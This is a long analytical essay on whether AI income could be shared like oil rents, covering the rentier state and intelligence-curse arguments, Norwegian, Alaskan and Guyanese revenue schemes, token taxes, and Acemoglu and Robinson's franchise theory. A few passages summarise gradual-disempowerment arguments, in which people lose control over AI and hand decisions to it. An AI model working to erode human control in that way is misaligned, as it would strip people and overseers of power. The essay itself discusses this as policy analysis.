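Oil money probably helps dictators stay in power, but there is little evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. In a review of the field, Ross (2015) finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general political resource curse exists, but they also find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

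### Generous and neglectful dictatorships

People under a dictatorship can be rich or poor, and theorists of the rentier state disagree about which to expect. The Intelligence Curse quotes at length from work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who describe two predictions. In one, rulers use oil money to keep the whole population content. In the other, a small elite keeps the money, because it doesn't need a healthy or educated population to get richer.

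Both have happened. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over 8,000 dollars a year in resource rents per person. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades afterwards. The difference in child deaths per 1,000 births is enormous:

| | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

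Oman's rulers expanded public services quickly, while Equatorial Guinea's president and his circle kept control of the oil money. Since the two countries had similar rents per person, the amount of money can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share more when they feel threatened.

Most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty, although writers who use oil states as a warning about AI sometimes suggest that they do. A country where most people were destitute could not have reduced child deaths to nine per 1,000. The United Nations Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, places both countries in its highest category. Equatorial Guinea or the Democratic Republic of Congo would be a better example of mass poverty, but war has also done great damage in Congo.

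Citizens of the Gulf monarchies typically get free schooling and health care, cheap energy and a good chance of a government job, and they pay little or no income tax. They have very little say in who governs them. Kuwait's elected parliament was a partial exception until the emir suspended it in 2024.

Migrant workers do not get the benefits that citizens receive, and they cannot vote. Foreigners make up almost nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and around four in ten in Saudi Arabia and Oman. They do most private-sector work, often for low pay, and many depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country.

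The Gulf economies would stop without migrant workers, yet the benefits go to citizens, many of whose jobs are a way of sharing out oil money. Benefits there depend more on citizenship than on how much the economy needs a person's work, which is evidence against the idea that governments look after the people whose work they need. Migrants have little bargaining power because employers can easily replace any one of them with another, and AI might put most workers in that position. Citizens would then depend on what they could claim as citizens.

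### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory of the rentier state to AI. They argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. If AI did nearly all the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and companies would earn profits from machines. Neither would gain much by investing in people. For instance, parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

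Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one that afflicts oil states. Even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and AI could replace them too. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out or the world stops buying it, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. A government funded by AI would face no such deadline. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind countries that let theirs reinvest the money.

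Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other governments' revenue came to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was setting in. The sign would be weak, because it would show that a government needed its people less, but not how it treated them. Norwegians, for example, are among the best-off people in the world.

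Ross's results don't show whether taxes on AI companies would have the same effect as oil revenue, because his measure of taxation combines personal and corporate taxes. A government funded entirely by taxes on five AI companies would count as fully tax-funded by that measure, though most of its citizens might pay no tax. Such a government would also depend on the companies' cooperation in a way that a government with its own oil company doesn't.

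Revenue alone does not explain why governments support their citizens, since rich democracies spend huge sums on pensions and health care for retired people, most of whom will never work again. Drago and Laine could answer that retired people vote, which is the other reason they give for governments to care about citizens. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether people would keep their political power after losing their economic value.

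### Tax, security forces and law

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their power over governments. Citizens visibly control a government through elections, but it also depends on them to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a state without it.

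One argument about tax is that governments have invested in people partly because skilled people produce more. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships when they built up mass education, and they became democracies about two generations later. A government funded by AI profits would have less reason to educate its people in the first place. If it were already democratic, it would lose less revenue by taking away civil liberties than a government that depended on taxing its citizens' work.

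Security forces can restrain a government because soldiers and police officers have families among the people they control. A government that harms the population too much risks losing their loyalty, and individual soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. The shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil money on the military, but in February 1979 the commanders declared the army neutral, and the government he had left behind collapsed. Autonomous weapons might let a government use force without depending on soldiers' willingness to fight, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew.

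Law depends on people in a similar way. Officials and judges interpret laws and can soften their effects, and citizens can read and challenge them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft more of the laws and decide more of the cases. Laws might then become so complicated that people would need another AI system to deal with them. Voters would still choose politicians and politicians would still pass laws, but both might rely on AI to explain what a law meant.

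Sharing the wealth could make citizens more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if most people lived on state payments, the government would gain economic influence over citizens, who would no longer have such influence over it. Andersen and Ross's findings give this worry some support, since oil seems to have helped dictators stay in power only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. Hirschman hoped that taxing an enclave would make up for its lack of other links to the economy, but these findings suggest that the revenue might also make a government harder to remove.

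When a government's revenue does not depend on citizens' work, it matters who controls that revenue and whether citizens could lose their payments for opposing the government. These concerns are not a good reason to leave AI profits untaxed, because most people would then have no share of the money and a few companies could end up with as much power as a state.

### Why established democracies might behave differently

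Norway is the obvious counterexample to the resource curse. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. It now saves much of its oil income in a public fund. Drago and Laine accept this and also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively democratic ones did not.

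Several of the countries that lead in AI are democracies, so their voters would only have to keep the power they have now, rather than win it from a dictator who already had the money. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI would also have a strong reason to demand a share of its profits.

Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that 2024 was the 19th year in a row in which freedom declined worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues would add that elections can continue while mattering less, as officials come to rely on AI for advice and no longer need much cooperation from the public. Norway's example can't settle the disagreement, because the country still depends on its people. If oil supplies about 30% of government revenue, the other 70% comes from elsewhere, much of it from people's work and spending, and Norway also needs nurses, engineers and soldiers. Norway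 shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but whether one would last if it hardly needed its people is untested.

It might also become very cheap to look after people. In the earlier example of people and machines competing for land, a subsistence income for everyone without land took only 4% of total rent. A government with only a slight wish to help might pay that much. But the low cost helps only if someone in power wants to pay or has to. Equatorial Guinea's rulers, for example, didn't help their citizens even though they could afford to.

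AI also might not produce large rents. An oil field stays valuable because nobody can make another one. If many companies offered equally good AI, competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it, and AI developers might earn little beyond that. Drago and Laine expect the developers to become the new rentiers, but they also expect landlords and energy companies to do very well. If the rents went to those owners instead, the government could tax them and still have little need to tax wages.

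Drago and Laine also assume that people will control AI, at least for a while. If people lost control of it, governments and companies could not count on receiving the income from it, and the comparison with oil would fail, because oil cannot act on its own.

Kulveit and colleagues think company owners could eventually lose their influence along with everyone else, even if every AI system did what its users asked. In their view, people could hand over one decision after another because AI made each one faster or better, and companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A list of shareholders would still name the legal owners long after they had stopped making the decisions.

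## Taxes, public funds and dividends as ways to share the income

Norway, Alaska and Guyana have all used income from oil, an industry that employs few of their people, to give residents money or services. All three rely on the fiscal linkage, in which the state collects part of an enclave's income and passes it on. They differ in how much they collect and how they use it.

### Norway's taxes, shares and fund

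Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and a special petroleum tax of 71.8%. They deduct the first tax before calculating the second, so the combined rate is 78%, according to *The petroleum tax system* on the official site Norsk Petroleum. On a profit of 100, a company pays 22 in company tax and then 71.8% of the remaining 78, or 56, in special tax.

Oil projects that would be profitable without the special tax remain profitable with it, despite the combined rate of 78%. Companies can deduct an investment immediately, and the state refunds the tax value of any loss, so the state is in effect a partner that pays most of the costs and takes most of the income. Leaving the ordinary company tax aside, a company that invests 100 gets 71.8 back and risks only 28.2 of its own money. If the project brings in 110 a year later, the company keeps 28.2% of that, or about 31. It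 has earned 10% on its own money, the same return as without the tax.

Oil companies often sell to their own affiliates and could shift profit abroad by charging them too little. A public council therefore sets "norm prices" for oil, which companies must use to calculate their taxable income.

The Norwegian state also earns petroleum income as an owner. When it awards a licence, it can take a direct stake in the field, paying that share of the costs and receiving the same share of the income. According to Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, the state had stakes in 44 producing fields at the end of 2024, and it owns 67% of the oil company Equinor. The direct stakes brought in 243 billion kroner in 2025, according to Petoro, the state company that manages them. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts the state's total net income from petroleum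 that year at about 664 billion kroner. The direct stakes and Equinor's dividends together supplied roughly two-fifths of that total.

The money goes into a fund that invests abroad. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 2.3 trillion dollars, or more than 400,000 dollars for each Norwegian. Under the spending rule, the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over good and bad years. The government assumed a return of 4% when the rule began in 2001 and has assumed 3% since its 2018 budget, according to its *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

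In 2026 the Norwegian government planned to spend 579 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund (*The Revised National Budget*). For 2027 it has proposed 608.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). The 2026 amount comes to about 11,000 dollars per person. It helps fund the whole government budget, including schools, hospitals and pensions, and is not paid out as a dividend.

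The rule also keeps the budget steady when markets fall. The fund lost 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, more than the government takes out in a year. At 3%, that loss lowers the amount available each year by only about 20 billion.

All this took a tax office that could audit large oil companies, a treasury that could afford to invest alongside them, and governments that left most of the money unspent for decades.

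### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays some of its oil money directly to residents. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund has since grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

The dividend formula in state law takes 21% of the fund's total realised income over the last five years, halves it and divides the result among eligible residents. If the fund had realised 4 billion dollars a year, the total payout would be 2.1 billion dollars, and each of 600,000 people would get 3,500 dollars.

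Alaskans now get much less than that. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the money like any other spending. Since then, politicians have in practice chosen the amount each year. Residents received $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people were due $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

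The 2026 payments total about 720 million dollars, less than a fifth of the 3.8 billion that the fund sent to the state in its latest financial year. Most of the rest pays for public services in a state with no income tax. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026) objects that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families. A 2,000-dollar cut does take a larger share of a lower income, a tenth of 20,000 dollars but only a hundredth of 200,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would take more from the person with the higher income.

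The dividend doesn't seem to have stopped people from working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of similar states and found no overall effect on employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others, which would be a consumption linkage created by the state's cash payments. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska, found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, though the effect has shrunk over time. Neither finding shows what people would do if a dividend had to replace their wages, since Alaska's has never been close to enough to live on.

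To pay a dividend like this, the state needs little more than a reliable list of residents and a way to send them money. The constitution protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the dividend.

### Guyana's contract and cash grants

Guyana has fewer than a million people and began producing oil in December 2019. Its economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 and more than 40% in 2024. Growth slowed in 2025 but stayed in double digits. By the end of that year, the country was producing about 900,000 barrels a day, roughly one for each resident. The oil companies have reported only about 6,000 Guyanese working in the industry.

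The government signed the main contract in 2016, before it had any experience of producing oil. ExxonMobil and its partners may use up to 75% of each year's oil to recover their costs. They split the remainder equally with the state and pay a 2% royalty. While costs take the full 75%, the state gets about $14.50 of every $100 worth of oil. Its share should rise as the companies recover what they spent, if they don't keep adding new projects and somebody checks the costs they claim.

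Guyana has also tried to strengthen the industry's other ties. A law passed in December 2021 reserves minimum shares of 40 kinds of goods and services, such as catering and office rental, for Guyanese companies. To qualify, a company must be at least 51% Guyanese-owned and employ mostly Guyanese. A foreign business could get around this rule by having a local partner pose as the owner, so the law needs inspectors who can find out who really owns and runs a supplier.

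The state's oil income goes into the Natural Resource Fund, which held about $3 billion at the end of 2024. The withdrawal rules let the government spend most of each year's income, mainly on roads, power and other public works. This spending is defensible in a country that lacked all of these, but it means the fund can't yet support the budget from its returns the way Norway's does.

In late 2024 Guyana's government also announced a one-off grant of 100,000 Guyanese dollars, about 480 US dollars, for every adult citizen, and payments continued into 2025. It had first planned to pay each household, then switched to individuals and had to register them. Alaska pays its dividend every year, whereas this grant gave nobody a claim to another payment.

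In all three places, the public owned the oil before any company pumped it. No government starts out owning the AI sector, so a state that wants part of the sector's income has to tax AI companies, buy stakes in them or bargain with them.

### Taxing the use of AI

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 about preparing for powerful AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories asked economists, governments and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build institutions that would steer it towards complementing people. The statement is four sentences long, as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) notes, and doesn't recommend a particular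 tax, fund or dividend. Mordecai Kurz, an economist who signed it, told AI Tech Brief that it was too weak because it gave the government no principle to pursue.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several specific proposals from the United States. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge to support displaced workers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the idea of taking 3% of the revenue from AI use.

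Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe how a token tax could work. The AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so even a country with no AI companies or data centres of its own could collect it.

Irwin and colleagues want such a tax because they expect taxes on work to bring in less. They use a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP:

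(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when the tax rises. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income and about 9% when they receive 10%.

The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that used AI to make something else would pay nothing. Economists often recommend such exemptions, because taxing what companies use in production discourages investment. But this exemption covers the case that makes people want the tax. If a furniture maker replaced its designers and clerks with AI, all the tokens it used would be exempt. The government would collect revenue only by taxing the furniture, which most countries already do.

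An AI company knows how many tokens its models have processed, and the tax office doesn't. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check the reports, in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own records, without access to the inside of the model.
2. If that doesn't work, the AI company pays a norm rate based on average use of that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's treatment of oil.
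3. As a last resort, the AI company has to show auditors how its model generates text.

The first two methods don't work reliably yet, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge, so a government that introduced the tax today would need the third. AI companies would probably resist that method to protect their trade secrets. Where one company owns both the model and the cloud, the government would also lose the independent record.

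Companies could lower their tax in several ways. They could divide the same text into tokens differently and report fewer of them, secretly run a cheaper model than the one they billed for, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model produces while it reasons. A customer could avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips to find such customers, but a register would be a large undertaking for a sales tax.

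A tax on AI use may not need to count tokens. Critics cited by Wossnig point out that each company decides what counts as a token, and that prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. A fixed charge per token would soon exceed the price. A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids this problem, and the government would only need to know the bill to collect it. An ordinary sales tax on AI services would therefore raise the same money without auditing token counts. Those counts would matter mainly for AI that has no separate price, such as an assistant included with a phone.

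### How capable AI would have to be to fund a transfer

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI must become before the government's share of its profits can pay for a large transfer to everyone. With some of its terms combined into R, the formula is:

γ* = [b / (Θ × (1 − c) × R)]^σ

- γ* is the required productivity of AI at the tasks machines can do, as a multiple of the productivity of earlier automation.
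- b is the cost of the transfer as a share of GDP.
- Θ is the fraction of AI's capital income that the public collects, through taxes or ownership.
- c is the fraction of that income that goes on running costs, such as computing and safety.
- R is the share of GDP that capital would earn from these tasks if γ were 1.
- σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

For the United States, Nayebi uses a transfer of 12,000 dollars a year for each adult, or 11% of GDP. Costs take 60% of the income, the government collects 14.5% of the rest, and σ is 0.66. Nayebi's result implies that R is about 14%, so the government initially receives 0.145 × 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.8% of GDP. It needs about 13.5 times as much to fund the transfer, so AI would have to be 13.5^0.66, or about 5.6, times as productive as earlier automation. If the government collected a third instead of 14.5%, the threshold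 would fall to 3.2.

But the American threshold can't be right. Costs take 60% of AI's capital income and the government collects 14.5% of the rest, which is only 5.8% of the total. Even if AI's capital income equaled GDP, this revenue would pay for only about half of the transfer. The formula still produces a threshold because it doesn't cap capital income at GDP. At a productivity of 5.6, capital income would be about 190% of GDP.

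With these costs, a government would have to collect at least 27.5% of capital income to fund the transfer, even if capital earned all of GDP. A government that collected a third could fund it if capital earned 83% of GDP. At Norway's petroleum rate of 78%, capital would have to earn 35% of GDP. At the current American rate, a government could fund a transfer of 5% of GDP only if capital earned at least 86% of GDP.

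Another reason to give the capability thresholds little weight is that, in Nayebi's production function, a rise in γ reduces output if capital and labour stay the same, whereas better technology should increase it. But Nayebi's main conclusion, that institutions matter as well as capability, is stronger than in the paper, because no improvement in AI can make up for a government collecting too little.

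### A simulated economy that imports its AI

Nayebi's formula doesn't explain how a government could collect a larger share when AI companies can move their profits. Wossnig's simulation, published in June 2026, addresses this. It models 2,000 people, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and counts every payment as somebody's income. In the simulation, robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work.

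The country in the main version resembles Britain and buys its AI from a foreign company. That company charges more than its services cost to provide, and the difference, a rent of about 13% of national output, leaves the country as a licence fee. Because local businesses can deduct the fee, the ordinary tax on company profits misses it. The foreign owner uses the rent to buy up the country's capital. Five policies had these long-run results:

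| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots stay where they work, but competition keeps the profit on them low. The levy and the tax on licence fees raise more because they apply to the payments that contain the economic rent. Tax treaties usually cap taxes on licence fees well below 30%, so few countries could charge that rate.

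These results assume that AI firms' rent stays at about an eighth of output, which Wossnig considers cautious. If AI firms can charge higher markups as customers come to depend on them, the rent reaches about a quarter of output and foreigners end up owning 82% of the country's capital. If AI production instead takes over a growing part of the economy, the rent is about a fifth of output. If both happen, it approaches half. In the last two cases, foreigners own at least 95% of the capital.

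The ownership figures depend on the foreign company reinvesting all its rent in the country. If it spent the rent on goods to take home, it would end up owning none of the country's capital, but investment would be lower, and output would be at least a quarter lower. The size of the rent is also an assumption about the future, since the leading AI companies were still losing money when Wossnig wrote.

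Taxing the rent could greatly reduce output. When Wossnig lets the AI company offer less in response to the levy, revenue still rises with the tax rate, but output falls to about 78% of what it would have been. The country would lose more than a fifth of its output to collect about 4% of it, so the loss would far exceed the revenue. Wossnig presents the size of this loss as illustrative, so the simulation is better evidence about which taxes reach the rent than about whether a country should impose them.

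In the simulation, a country where the AI owners live, such as the United States, keeps the rent. This makes its residents less equal, but the government can tax the owners directly. A 5% annual wealth tax reduces inequality to roughly the level in the country with a foreign owner.

### Royalties on data centres

Some American communities want a share of the income from data centres, like the share oil regions get from wells. *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, published in the newsletter Polimetrics, takes no position on whether they should get one, but describes a share of revenue as more practical than a share of profit. A company can reduce a single building's reported profit to almost nothing by adjusting what its subsidiaries charge one another. Wyoming and North Dakota avoid this problem with oil by taxing extraction, whether or not the well makes a profit.

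Polimetrics points out that a fixed rule in state law would also avoid separate negotiations, which well-organised local groups can use to benefit themselves. A state-wide rule could spread the money beyond the few counties where data centres cluster, such as Loudoun County in Virginia. It would be a sharp change for the many states that now give data centres tax breaks.

The amount a royalty can raise depends on the site's advantage over the alternatives. Suppose a county's strong grid connection saves a company 20 million dollars a year compared with the next-best place. The county could charge up to 20 million a year before the company would be better off leaving, even if the company earned billions from the models it ran there. If every state charged the same royalty, companies couldn't avoid it by moving to another state, but they could still build abroad.

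### When owners and data centres can move

Suppose a foreign AI company sells services worth 100 in a country and makes a true profit of 60 on them. Its local subsidiary pays the parent a large licence fee and reports a profit of 5. A 25% tax on reported profit then raises 1.25, while a 10% tax on sales raises 10. A public fund that owned 10% of the company would have a claim to 6 of the profit, though it would see the cash only when the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares. Each of these claims responds differently when something moves:

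| Public claim | If the data centre moves abroad | If the owner moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on company profits | Shrinks if the profit moves too | Shrinks as licence fees carry profit out |
| Tax on residents' use of AI | Unchanged | Unchanged, if foreign sellers can be made to pay |
| Royalty on the data centre | Lost | Unchanged |
| Public shareholding | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the other country taxes or blocks the dividends |

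Norway's norm prices for crude oil could be a model for repairing the tax on profits, but the method would be harder to apply to AI. A tax office would decide what licence fee was reasonable and ignore anything above it. The method works for crude oil because unrelated companies trade it every day at public prices. A unique AI model has no such market price, so the tax office and the company would argue in court about what a fair licence fee was.

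A tax on use doesn't depend on where the company reports its profit. In Wossnig's simulation, the levy raised 3.7% of output whether all of the computing took place in the country or only a fifth of it. This follows from how the simulation defines the tax, but revenue that doesn't depend on location is also the tax's main practical attraction. However, the seller may raise its prices, so that residents pay part of the tax, and powerful countries may retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce a token tax together because of this risk. A poor country whose residents buy little AI would not collect much.

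An advantage of shares is that their owner can live anywhere. Norway's fund held an average of 1.5% of each of the world's listed companies in 2025, according to Oil & Gas 360 (2025). If listed AI companies made a trillion dollars a year, Norwegians would have a claim to about 15 billion of it, or some 2,700 dollars each, even if Norway hosted no data centres. Singapore also draws on public investments, and Nayebi notes that its government may spend up to half of the long-run returns it expects on its reserves.

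A government that buys shares at the market price has already paid for the profits that investors expect. It earns more than an ordinary return only if AI companies do better than expected. The shares could still be good insurance, because they would pay most in a future where machines had taken over people's work. Poor countries, which may need this insurance most, have the least money to buy it.

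Norway acquired its stakes in oil fields on favourable terms. Because companies need its permission to drill, it can take a stake by paying its share of the development costs, which can be far less than that share of the oil is worth. A government could similarly ask for shares in AI companies in return for land, power or permits. It would have to ask before the companies had built what they needed, and it would have little bargaining power if they could get the same things from a neighbouring country without giving up shares.

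## What would make the sharing last

Alaska's politicians have cut the state's dividend even though the adults who receive it can vote. People who had lost their jobs to AI would find a cut harder to resist, because they couldn't go on strike and the government wouldn't need their taxes. Any plan to share the AI sector's income therefore faces what economists call a commitment problem, because everybody can see in advance that whoever promises to pay will later have reason to stop. More generally, people often have little reason to believe an elite's promise of reform because the elite can go back on it, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained in its background paper for that year's economics prize, awarded to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson.

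### Why elites extended the vote

The rich men who governed nineteenth-century Britain gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich extended the vote because they feared a revolution and couldn't prevent one with money alone. Revolutions are possible only now and then, for instance during a slump, and the poor knew that the rich could stop paying them once the danger had passed. The vote was worth more to the poor than temporary payments because it let them set taxes in quiet years too. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) later wrote that political institutions also regulate who will hold power in the future.

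In a simplified version of their model, nine-tenths of the population earn 10 a year each and the rest earn 310, so the average is 40. The highest workable tax takes half of all income, and the government shares the money out equally. A revolution would destroy 55% of the economy and leave the remainder to the poor.

| What happens | Average yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| No transfers | 10 |
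| Transfers only when revolution threatens, one year in ten | 11.5 |
| Revolution | 20 |
| Transfers only when revolution threatens, four years in five | 22 |
| The poor have the vote and tax the rich every year | 25 |

If revolution is possible only one year in ten, the poor would rather revolt than accept temporary transfers, so the rich extend the vote. If it is possible four years in five, transfers are enough and the rich can keep power. The threshold in this example is two years in three. A promise of money can be credible without the vote if the people who receive it are able to revolt most of the time. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

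British history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, opposed universal suffrage and said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s the House of Commons saw no need for another reform, but it passed one in 1867, after a sharp downturn and riots in Hyde Park. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that causes other than fear, such as changing values, probably also contributed, especially to votes for women. They also found the American evidence more mixed.

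### If machines do the work and the fighting

In this model the poor threaten the rich because they could seize the economy, whether or not anyone needs their work. Automating their jobs would make a promise of money even harder to believe. If AI cut a poor person's income from 10 to 2 and the rich gained the difference, the poor would have less to lose from revolting, and temporary transfers would satisfy them only if the threat of revolution was present about 95% of the time.

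Automating soldiers would have the opposite effect. If a revolution could never succeed, the rich would have no reason to offer money or votes, and the poor would be left with 2 a year.

The order in which AI replaced different workers would therefore matter a lot. If it replaced office workers before police officers and soldiers, there would be a period in which people had lost their wages but a government still couldn't easily rule them by force. Everyone might also see that this period would end, which would make a promise of future payments worth less than it was in 1832 and a lasting share of power worth more.

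### Votes and courts

The vote is a better guarantee than money only if nobody can take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can, because it is hard to exclude people once they have formed political parties. But by their own account, French men gained universal suffrage in 1849, new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power a year later. Acemoglu and Robinson also note in *Theory of Political Transitions* that many military coups in Latin America aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. Taking the vote away is hard partly because people resist, so automated force would make the vote less secure as well as weaken the threat that first produced it.

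Courts also depend on officials and police officers to carry out their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues value these people's ability to refuse orders, but refusal can help or harm the public. Regan's *Bougainville* describes a case of each in that region of Papua New Guinea, the site of Panguna, once one of the world's largest copper mines. In 1980 local landowners blocked the mine's roads, and the police minister wanted riot squads to clear them. The regional police commander, Ila Geno, refused and helped negotiate instead, and the landowners got a better compensation agreement. In December 1988 the deputy prime minister agreed to renegotiate the mine's terms, but police then arrested the landowners' representatives against his instructions. The landowners' leader, Francis Ona, felt betrayed, and the violence grew.

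Perfectly obedient machines would have cleared the roadblocks in 1980 and left the negotiators alone in 1988. Much would depend on whom such machines obeyed. Robots that accepted only orders a court could review might protect an election better than human police do. If they obeyed only a president or a company, voters could not enforce a result that the president or company disliked.

People can also lose a vote's benefits without any use of force if someone else can overrule the result. In 2019, 97.7% of Bougainville's voters chose independence, but the result needed the support of three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's parliament. Xinhua's *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville region's bid for independence* (2026) reports that members rejected it by 81 votes to 25 on 2 December 2026. Few people had expected parliament to agree, partly because the country was reluctant to lose access to Bougainville's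 minerals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region*. The prime minister proposed that parliament return to the question after 15 years of self-government, as Pal and Craymer (2026) report in *Papua New Guinea parliament votes against Bougainville region's independence bid*. The referendum was non-binding, so parliament was within its rights to reject the result.

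### Property rights

Reserving some land and energy for humans, or giving every citizen shares in AI companies, is appealing because people who own land or shares don't need anyone to renew a payment each year. Without such a policy, property rights protect only people who already own something. These rights also depend on a government willing to enforce them.

Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, explains why even a selfish elite might protect other people's property. Nobody would invest if the elite could seize whatever they built, so the elite can gain by limiting its own power. It loses this reason if it no longer wants other people's investment. That would nearly be the case at Edhan and Hellman's breakaway, the point at which owners' savings alone can pay for further automation.

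The owners of an AI sector would still want the law to protect their shares from one another. A legal system that protects someone with a billion shares may also protect someone with ten with little extra effort, which is a point in favour of small holdings. But governments have often treated large and small owners differently. In the late 1960s, many people who held the land around Panguna under local custom opposed the mine. The Australian colonial administration sent in officials and police, and the mining company obtained leases over about 13,000 hectares. Regan describes villages that had to move and lost most or all of their garden land. The landowners received compensation, but they had agreed to the rates before they knew how much damage the mine would do.

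Much of the compensation also failed to reach the people it was meant for. Officials divided the land into 829 blocks and registered "customary heads", who were supposed to share the payments with their relatives. Some heads kept the money or favoured certain relatives. The population was also growing quickly, so the average share shrank and most young adults got little. Ona's branch of the family got almost nothing from an uncle who was the registered head for five blocks. According to one relative, he would burn banknotes in front of them when they asked for help.

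A public share in AI could go wrong in the same way if it went to heads of households, or only to people alive when the scheme began. Guyana avoided the first mistake when it switched its cash grants from households to individuals. To avoid the second, a country would have to set aside shares for people not yet born, or put all the shares in a fund that pays whoever is a citizen when each payment is made.

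Owning property may not keep people influential, even if the law protects their ownership. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Losing influence would matter less to someone who only wanted a secure income, provided the newly powerful left existing property alone.

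### The mine that landowners closed

People without votes or secure property may still be able to stop production. Panguna is the strongest example, because Regan describes it as the only large mine in the world that violence by the host community has closed for the long term. Between 1972 and 1989 the mine's cash revenues went to four groups:

| Recipient | Million kina | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea's government | 1,078 | 61.5% |
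| Private investors | 577 | 32.9% |
| Bougainville's provincial government | 75 | 4.3% |
| Local landowners | 24 | 1.4% |

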